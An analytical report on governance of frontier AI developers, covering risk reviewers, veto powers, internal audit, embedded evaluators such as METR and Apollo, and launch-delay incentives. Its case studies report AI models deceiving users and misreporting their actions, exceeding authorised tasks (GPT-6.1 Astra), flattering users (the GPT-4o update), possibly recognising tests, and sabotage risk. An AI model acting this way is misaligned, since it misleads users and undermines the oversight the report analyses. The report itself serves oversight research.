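Anthropic's approval rule applies when a decision relies on marginal risk, the argument that a company under competitive pressure would find most tempting. But management writes the report, so it largely determines whether the decision relies on that argument. If the officer and the chief executive conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, the rule doesn't apply, even if the trustees would have disagreed.

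In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust some ways to get information. The trustees can now request an external review of a Risk Report, they approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief them regularly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also includes a closing commentary from the Trust, which at least lets the trustees disagree in public.

Outside review becomes mandatory much later. GovAI explains that it applies when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic would call a model highly capable if it could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI research had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

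Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, is sceptical of the whole arrangement. He acknowledges that the policy gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust "veto points" over big advances in capability. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and asks mainly for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. He is right that this weakens a veto, because a trustee who finds the argument unpersuasive has to out-argue the people who built the model instead of pointing to a fixed rule that the release would break.

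A developer can also loosen its own fixed rules and judge its own breaches of them. To its credit, Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of its policy changes, which includes a 2024 review of its own compliance. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

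### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a corporate body, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, to approve the company's response when a model came close to a danger threshold. Approval is a stronger power than OpenAI's group has. But because Google listed the councils only as examples, outsiders couldn't tell which of them had to agree, or which would prevail if two disagreed.

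At Microsoft, the Executive Officers or their delegates decide whether to release a model. Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most powerful models. A reviewer from another company is harder for a chief executive to pressure, but Microsoft planned to sell the same models.

The Future of Life Institute rated how developers make go/no-go decisions, and Meta did well while xAI did badly. A high score doesn't mean that a developer has an independent reviewer, since a company can have a clear procedure in which one executive decides everything.

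### The five tests

The table applies the tests from the first section to the four reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Unclear" means the companies' published policies leave the answer in doubt.

| Reviewer | Reporting line | Pay | Budget | Access | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises the chief executive or his designee | Members are company staff | The leadership funds work under the framework | Sees both reports and can ask for more tests | The leadership appoints members for one year |
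| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Unclear | Unclear | Can demand reports and information from executives | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides alongside the chief executive | A co-founder has held the post | Gets the resources for carrying out the policy | Receives the internal experts' assessments | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside management | Anthropic designed it to give trustees no financial interest | Unclear | Regular briefings, and can request external review | Trustees elect their successors |

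Reviewers are less independent the closer they are to the evidence, and the most independent ones rely on briefings. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because understanding a frontier model takes full-time work inside a company. But a board committee or a trust could have its own technical staff with direct access to test results, so that it would not have to rely on the executives it oversees for evidence that might count against them.

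### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has published one set of internal challenges in unusual detail. They concern sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people who rely on it, for instance by distorting evidence about its own safety. Under an earlier version of its policy, once a model became good enough at AI research, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with such risks. No model had crossed that threshold, but the company wrote a trial report on the models it had in use in the summer of 2025.

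Anthropic asked two reviewers to find fault with its sabotage risk report. One was METR, an outside organization, and the other was Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in its safety work. The company published both reviews with the report in October 2025. In the report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Both reviewers accepted that conclusion but disputed parts of the argument and evidence, and they suggested improvements for later reports.

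It is a serious criticism when reviewers accept a safety case's conclusion but doubt its argument, because the conclusion may be true for reasons that won't last. Anthropic itself expects early safety cases to rely heavily on what models can't yet do. That argument works for a weak model but becomes less convincing with each new one. If the other arguments in the case have flaws, the company needs to know before it depends on those arguments.

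Anthropic's practice changed over the following months, although it is hard to tell how much the reviewers influenced it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company committed to writing a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It explained that ruling out the research threshold had come to require more subjective judgements than it would like. The commitment removed an incentive to decide that a model fell just short of the threshold, since the company would have to write the report either way. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and published a report anyway. Later that month Anthropic made Risk Reports on all its deployed models a regular requirement.

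The first reviews came after the models were already in use, so they tested the company's argument, and neither reviewer had to say whether a launch should go ahead. Even so, this is the best public example of a developer recording dissent, because readers can see where the reviewers thought the company had argued badly. The debate has continued, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an October post, devotes a section to METR's questions about the methodology of the Risk Reports.

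### What outside ratings measure

Several outside groups rate developers. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%, so most developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. Among other gaps, companies rarely stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or at what level of capability they would pause development.

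The Future of Life Institute has independent experts grade each company, using public information and the companies' survey answers. In its December 2025 index, no developer scored above C+.

These ratings are useful for comparing promises, but they are mostly based on what companies publish. xAI got the institute's best score for clearly defined risk owners when its published framework was still a draft that only promised to appoint them. Conversely, a company with a fearless safety reviewer and a badly written policy would score poorly. Frameworks don't show how often a chief executive has overruled the reviewers, and the public would probably learn more from that number than from the other 65 criteria combined.

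### Should reviewers have a veto?

The case for a veto starts with the fact that a company may not pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose that delaying a launch by a month costs a company $500 million, and that releasing the model now risks $200 billion of harm that the delay would prevent. If the company had to pay for all of the harm, it should delay whenever the probability of harm is above 0.25% ($500 million divided by $200 billion). But companies can go bankrupt, and victims can't always prove who hurt them. If the company expects to pay only a twentieth of the damage, it will delay only when the probability is above 5%. A chief executive could therefore launch at 3% without being reckless, just by serving the shareholders' interests.

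A reviewer with a veto has the opposite problem. She gets blamed for a disaster but no credit for a launch, so these incentives would lead her to delay at almost any probability of disaster. Delay can also harm people outside the company, such as those who would have used the model to find security flaws before attackers did. The figures are invented, but a company that gave a veto to someone with no stake in the launch would be replacing a bias toward release with a bias toward delay.

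One argument for having reviewers advise while the chief executive decides is that everyone knows who is responsible for the decision. If a committee can block a release, the chief executive can say after an accident that the committee approved it. The chief executive also knows things that a safety reviewer may not, such as whether a rival is about to release the same capability with weaker safeguards.

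Chief executives do sometimes stop releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both decisions are evidence for trusting an accountable executive, but they came after a summer of very public failures. They are weaker evidence of what an executive would do if the warning were private, the company's record were clean and a rival were launching the following week.

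Accountability also works badly for the risks that developers worry about most. A bank's chief executive who ignores his risk staff can lose his job and his bonus, and the bank's customers can often get their money back. Firing someone after an AI model has helped cause a pandemic would do little to repair the harm. The more permanent the harm, the stronger the case for letting someone else block a release beforehand.

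A reasonable compromise is a temporary hold. If the reviewers formally object, the launch stops for a fixed period, say ten days, while the board hears both sides. The chief executive can still argue for the launch, but he can't go ahead before the board has considered the objection. If the board lets him proceed, it records its reasons and the reviewers' dissent. Because the hold is temporary, it limits the damage if the reviewers are too cautious. OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision, so the company would mainly need to remove the leadership's right to proceed without waiting. Anthropic could let its trustees place the same hold on any Risk Report, whichever argument the report relies on.

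A hold would work only if reviewers were willing to use it. They may never formally object if the executive they would be delaying decides each year whether to reappoint them. Outsiders could then mistake the absence of holds for a run of safe launches.

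## What would internal audit add, and do developers have it?

Directors need a source other than the chief executive to learn whether reviewers feel free to object and whether the company really holds launches until their reviews are done. In most large companies, directors would turn to internal audit, the third line, whose staff check how well the company manages risk and report to the board.

Internal auditors examine whether a company can rely on its safety work, which is different from the testing and review that developers already do. Model evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a web server. Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave, and a safety team reads the results and decides whether to recommend a launch. Suppose red-teamers report twelve flaws and the tracking system lists all twelve as closed. An auditor might discover that engineers fixed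 eight, and that the system closed the other four automatically when a deadline passed. Another round of red-teaming might find the four flaws again, but it wouldn't explain why the company thought it had fixed them.

According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the directors how much risk the company is running, while the head of audit tells them how far they can trust the chief risk officer's reports. He also warns that people outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" for any check by a company's own staff. A researcher who tests a colleague's model and reports to the head of research isn't doing internal audit, because her boss can suppress the result.

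### The case for an audit team

Much of Schuett's argument concerns the evaluations that inform release decisions. Developers may never test for a particular capability, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who build a model often test it during development, and they have reasons to play down bad results. Most tests record only how a model behaves, so a model able to deceive its testers could pass them. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and challenge biased readings of the results. They could also try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show how well the tests generalise.

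Deception is already a practical concern. In its draft prospectus for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that a model's possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Auditors can't remove that limitation, but they could tell the directors how much of the case for a release depends on tests that the model may have recognised.

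Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. If inadequate safeguards mean an expensive delay, the people involved will be tempted to find the safeguards adequate, and may comply only on paper. Auditors would expose some of this by attending meetings and interviewing staff. Schuett adds that staff could take concerns to auditors in confidence. He cites OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023, as an example of directors who depended on an executive for information. Its members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit team would have changed the outcome.

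Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But companies that pay for a good audit team may be better run in other ways, and stopping an employee from stealing is a different problem from stopping a model from helping to build a weapon. In an earlier version of the article, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett admitted that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he expected.

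That version also cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts (about 44 people) agreed or strongly agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.) *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) reports the survey, which invited 92 people from AGI labs, academia and civil society. About 55% replied.

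The survey is weaker evidence of support for internal audit than the percentage suggests. The researchers chose whom to invite, and the 41 people who didn't reply may have been less keen on new rules for labs. Respondents also agreed with many of the 50 statements they considered, and 98% favoured red-teaming, third-party model audits and several other measures. Internal audit was popular, but somewhat less so than third-party model audits. Respondents could agree with a statement without saying what a lab should give up to carry it out.

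Schuett concedes three main limits, the first of which is that internal audit could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he suspects that auditors would still have found flaws in its methods. If the board had then ordered OpenAI to repeat the work, the release might have been delayed by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could also benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That is weak support, because investors were reacting to Bard's mistakes, and a model that answers accurately may still be dangerous.

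Management can also capture the auditors. Executives may informally influence an audit team that is independent on the organisation chart, so Schuett wants outside auditors and independent red teams as well. The benefits also depend on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both AI and auditing. He suggests that developers hire some auditors and teach them AI, and train some AI governance specialists in auditing. Of the three limits, the lack of expertise seems the most serious at first, because auditors who can't follow the technical work will tend to check only whether the forms are complete.

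### Designing the audit

The 2023 version of Schuett's article included a blueprint for setting up an audit team, based on the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, but the later version leaves open how developers should set one up. Gomez, Buick and colleagues took up the question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), partly because the EU's code of practice calls for developers to assign responsibility for assurance. They work at or with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI governance research. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the people and committees who make decisions about it.

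| Level | What auditors check | What they can miss | How soon findings go stale | Cost and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether classifiers hold up under attack | Theft of the model's weights | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | High |
| System | Whether security, logging, monitoring and incident response work in real use | How often attacks succeed, and whether the company should have released the model | More slowly | Medium |
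| Governance | Whether release gates, escalation and board oversight work, and whether decision-makers have the right information | Technical controls that fail in practice | Slowest | Low |

The cheapest audit is therefore also the easiest for an unsafe company to pass. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but its staff didn't patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. An auditor who read only the policies could have given Equifax a good report. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the levels of audit, so that a failure at one level can show up at another.

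Developers already pay for outside tests of their models, so a new audit team would probably add most by starting with systems and governance. It would still need to look at some technical evidence. For example, a monitoring policy may require engineers to review alarms within a day, and the team would have to check the logs to find out whether they do.

The company also has to decide who does the auditing. Its own employees know how it works, can follow a problem for years, and can keep sensitive information inside the company. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and a safety researcher who moves to the audit team shouldn't audit controls she recently helped to design. An outside firm can start sooner and brings experience from other companies, but it may want to sell consulting to the people it audits, and the company has to share sensitive information more widely. Monzo, a British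 online bank, went from fully outsourced audit to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The head would own the audit plan and follow up on repairs, and could ask outsiders to examine, say, tests for sabotage. The arrangement needs clear rules about who owns a finding. The outsiders may also contribute less if they never see the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the underlying sensitive material, so readers of the review still have to trust the people who wrote the responses.

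Deciding how often to audit is harder at an AI developer than at most companies. Elsewhere, a yearly audit is standard for high-risk areas. But Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train notable models doubles about every six months and that major releases come roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit's finding about a classifier could therefore apply to a model few people still use. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take time from the safety staff whose work they check. Even a rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks, which is between a third and a half of the gap between major releases.

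The proposed solution is to audit some things more often than others. Auditors would review committees and stable systems yearly and the riskiest models and controls more often, especially after an incident. Software could check some system controls continuously, such as whether logs are complete. But someone would have to audit that software, and it would need a feed of sensitive data that would itself be worth stealing.

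Secrecy is the other difficulty. Auditors normally have unrestricted access to whatever they need, but a copy of a frontier model's weights is a dangerous thing to give an extra person. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds:

- *Structural* information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide. They think auditors should see all of it.
- *Procedural* information describes how controls should work. It could help an attacker get around them.
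- *Operational* information includes interviews and incident records, and shows what staff actually do.
- *Technical* information includes logs, code, test results and the weights. It is the most dangerous to leak, but auditors can't judge a model without some of it.

A company can let auditors inspect technical material in a sealed "clean room", or limit how much they see and for how long. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research temporary access to a limited amount of two models' private reasoning. If the company refuses even restricted access, the auditors should give only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't verify, and the board should ask why the company refused.

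### Auditing a release gate

Suppose a developer's policy is that no new version of a model may reach customers or staff without a release committee's approval. An auditor picks 25 of the past year's releases at random and finds an approval for each. If 10% of releases had really bypassed the gate, the chance that a sample of 25 would miss every bypass is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. (This treats each pick as independent, which is close enough if the company made several hundred releases.)

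A sample of 25 releases has about a 7% chance of missing the problem if 10% of releases skip the gate. That chance may be tolerable, but a 10% bypass rate is very bad. If only 2% of releases skipped the gate, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and the auditor would have to check about 149 releases to get that below 5%. With 25 clean results, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the bypass rate is below about 11%. A director who reads "no exceptions found" is likely to assume the rate is lower than that.

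The list the auditor samples from matters even more. If it comes from the committee's own records, it includes only releases that went through the committee, so she will find no bypasses however many releases she checks. She needs a list the committee doesn't control, such as server records of every model version that has answered a request. A computer can match a full year of those versions against the approvals, so she doesn't need a sample to find missing approvals.

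Even a complete match would leave some questions:

- Did the approval come before the first real request, and did it cover that group of users? Approval for a small trial doesn't cover a public launch.
- Did engineers change something important without creating a new version, for example by connecting the model to the internet?
- Who can put a model into service without approval? The auditor can ask an engineer to try it with a harmless dummy model and see whether the system refuses.
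- How often have staff used the emergency route, and did anyone review those cases afterwards?

The auditor should also talk to the engineers, who will know about shortcuts that leave no record. She should pick some releases deliberately, because bypasses probably cluster in the week before a big launch or just after a rival's announcement.

None of this shows whether the committee does a good job. If it approved all sixty releases it reviewed, they may all have been safe, or its members may have felt unable to refuse. To find out, the auditor would read the evidence for several difficult decisions, look for any conditions the committee attached, and check whether the teams met them. She may need an outside specialist to tell weak tests from strong ones.

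The auditor might tell the board that three versions reached staff without approval, that one team was responsible for all of them, and that the team's emergency permission had no expiry date. Management, not the auditor, then has to design the fix.

### Which developers have auditors?

Schuett searched public information in 2023, including shareholder filings by US-listed companies, and found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta seemed to have internal audit teams, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed not to. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's auditors could presumably examine it. In the later version, Schuett writes that no frontier developer seems to have an internal audit team. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding unless he no longer counts parent companies or general corporate audit teams.

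His finding may be out of date for the younger companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. A company of that size could easily have hired auditors without announcing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone gave assurance about developers' overall governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks. What assurance they found came from outside tests of particular models and from security certificates.

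The existence of an audit team is also weak evidence of what it audits. Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are right and whether its controls would catch an error or a fraud. They may check who can change the billing system but never who can change a misuse classifier. A safety auditor would need the same standing but different knowledge. Job advertisements for internal auditors are weak evidence too, because a company preparing to list its shares may want them mainly to test its accounting controls.

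Anthropic is a good example because it made its prospectus public in October 2026. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That committee would be a natural place to send safety audits. Without auditors of its own, a committee of two outside directors depends heavily on what management and any outside evaluators tell it.

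Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its IPO filing to risk factors and warns that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Describing these risks to investors doesn't assure them that the company's controls work, which would require testing the controls.

Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq. Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some ordinary requirements. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. It still needs an audit committee of independent directors, which US securities rules require of listed companies, chiefly to oversee accounting and the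 outside auditors.

Stock exchanges differ on whether listed companies must have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange has long required one. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. A company could comply with the New York rule even if its internal auditors never reviewed its safety framework, so a listing alone is unlikely to give any developer a safety audit.

An internal audit team could check a developer's public claims about safety. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. An auditor could ask who chose the week, what counted as safety work, and what the figure was in other weeks.

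### Embedded outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If the companies allow it, these evaluators could do much of a safety auditor's work.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding privileged material could matter after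 a serious incident, when lawyers often run the investigation.

METR has the top level of access in a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. In the middle tier, evaluators will get less information but can still publish without approval. In the bottom tier, they do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

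Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Their objection is reasonable, because even if Accenture doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive, the partners who sell its Claude projects won't want a harsh report on Claude.

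OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and a second of about eight weeks is intended for early 2027. Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. METR will examine one training run. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a broader METR assessment of its monitoring, because the two haven't settled the scope.

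Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction would still be a serious problem for an auditor, because auditors hear in interviews about shortcuts that leave no record, and those are hard to establish another way.

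Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI has chosen credible evaluators, but he objects that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. He is right to single this out, because it is the main thing an internal auditor would check. Under the terms he reports, the evaluators can replace part of a model-level audit, and Apollo's and METR's work on monitoring covers part of a system-level one, but they can't tell the board whether the release gate works.

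METR's role at Anthropic is closer to a full safety audit, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. METR also has an advantage over internal auditors, who report to the board and usually can't warn the public if the directors do nothing. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily, whereas regulators choose bank inspectors and back them with legal powers.

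Six people also can't watch every control at a company of more than 5,000, and METR is known for its knowledge of dangerous models. Somebody still has to check whether a departed engineer can log in, and whether a repair worked three months after a finding. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix in which a permanent head of audit would do that routine work and call in METR for difficult technical questions. The head could also bring METR's findings to the directors and tell them which ones management hadn't resolved.

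## What happens when a safety objection would delay a launch?

When a reviewer asks for more time before a launch, the downside of waiting is easier to see than the benefit. Everyone at the company knows if it misses the launch date, but if it waits and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or only gave a rival a month's head start.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They imagined an employer who wants two kinds of work from the same person but can measure only one. If the employer pays for the measurable work, the employee does more of it and less of the other. Teachers, for example, may spend less time teaching creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores. An AI developer can easily measure whether staff release a model on time, but not how well they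 make sure it won't cause harm.

In a simplified version of their model, where the employer can't measure safety at all, the best bonus rate for speed is

b = (V − kS) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here V is the value to the company of an extra unit of work on speed, and S is the value of an extra unit of work on safety. For each extra unit of work on speed, the employee drops k units of safety work, where k is between 0 and 1. The denominator, which reflects how noisy the measure of speed is (σ²) and how much the employee dislikes uncertain pay (r), can shrink the bonus but can't change its sign. If k is 0.5 and safety work is worth twice as much as work on speed, the best bonus for speed is zero. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people put some effort into their jobs without a bonus, so the employee would still do some safety work on a flat salary. The same reasoning applies to promotions and praise.

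Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another. A developer could then reward its launch team for speed and pay its safety reviewers a flat salary. This is a good argument for separate reviewers, but they help only if they can affect the launch decision. If the head of the launch team can ignore them, the decision still rests with someone who is rewarded for speed.

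### An invented launch

Good pay arrangements inside the company don't solve the whole problem because, as in the argument for a veto, the company itself may gain from a launch that harms others. In a hypothetical case, delaying a launch would cost the company $40 million, while shipping now carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, of which the company would have to pay a tenth.

The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, but the firm's share of that is only $10 million. By shipping, the firm avoids the $40 million cost of delay and takes on an expected cost of $10 million, so it gains $30 million on average. Society as a whole, including the firm, accepts $100 million of expected harm to save $40 million, so it loses $60 million on average. The firm would prefer to delay only if it expected to pay more than 40% of the damage.

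In practice, nobody knows that the chance is 1%. Suppose the reviewer believes it is 1% and the head of product believes it is 0.1%. If the head of product is right, the expected harm is $10 million, and shipping is the better choice for society too. They can't easily settle their disagreement with evidence. Even if the risk were 1% per launch, a company would get through a hundred launches without a disaster about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so such a record is compatible with either estimate.

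Whether a safety objection delays a launch may depend on who has the burden of proof. The model will probably launch on time if the reviewer has to show that it is dangerous, but it may be delayed if the product team has to show that it is safe.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI put this burden on the people who had doubts. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout, it acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

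The objections came from expert testers who had talked to the model before launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and the evaluations OpenAI used for launch decisions didn't test for it. The results of those evaluations looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which the company gave the update to a small group of users and compared their responses with other users'. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It wrote only that "we" had made the decision, so the public doesn't know who made it or whether the testers could have appealed.

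OpenAI ran into Holmström and Milgrom's problem twice. It trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure whether people like an answer but not whether it is good for them. It then relied on similar evidence when it decided to launch, and a second measure of what users like won't reveal the mistake if they like flattery.

The testers seem to have been overruled because they had only a feeling to set against the other side's numbers. A rush to beat competitors doesn't explain the decision very well, since OpenAI mentioned no deadline and holding back an update to an existing model would probably have done the company little harm. OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

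That July, OpenAI postponed an open-weights model, which anyone would be able to download and run on their own computer. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, it was the second postponement, and Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model in August. The case for waiting was unusually strong because a company can withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update in a few days but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

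Deadlines had been a more obvious problem at OpenAI the year before. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that the company had compressed its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had also promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, spread over four years, but never delivered it. When Leike complained publicly about the company's priorities, Altman agreed that it had "a lot more to do".

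### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The decision is the clearest public case of a safety objection stopping a launch at the company.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI's researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. These problems matter more because OpenAI had designed the model to do long tasks with little supervision. A user who isn't watching may have only the model's own report of what happened.

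Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. She had also told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal didn't say which ones. Jain explained the decision publicly, but she may not have made it. It is also unclear whether the decision went through the process in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the dangerous capabilities the framework tracks don't include deceiving users, exceeding instructions or sycophancy.

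Unlike OpenAI's testers in 2025, its researchers in 2026 had measurements that got worse from one version to the next. The company had also promised to block launches over this sort of behaviour, and it did. But other test results had improved. Jain said the new model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. A developer that looked mainly at how many tasks the model finished might have concluded that it was better. The two changes could plausibly have a common cause, though OpenAI hasn't said so, since a model that is less willing to give up may also be less willing to stop at the limits of its permissions.

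It is hard to estimate how much the decision cost OpenAI. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that other models would follow soon. Customers therefore had recent OpenAI models to use while they waited. The company was also under close scrutiny because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and another incident involving a model that ignored its limits could have been very expensive. As in the invented example, the decision depended partly on the cost of delay, which was lower than usual, and on OpenAI's share of any harm, which was higher, so the company might have reached the same decision purely out of self-interest.

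Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Under that policy, staff could keep using a model that failed the test for public release. A model that exceeds its authorisation can also do damage inside the company, perhaps more than it could among users, because internal systems hold the company's code and other models.

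### What a delay costs Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see how much a developer's income depends on new models, but Anthropic had to tell investors before its stock-market listing. It said in its prospectus that customers use its products more, and so pay more, when it releases new models, and that no company can stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

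That doesn't mean Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months, because many customers who switch to a new model would have kept paying for the old one. How many would leave depends on what rivals released in the meantime. But Yeni Şafak also notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, so customers who want the best available model will often have a reason to move to a rival.

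A delay also hurts Anthropic more because its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers. If a delay cuts revenue by $100 million, the rent stays the same, so most of the $100 million comes out of profit.

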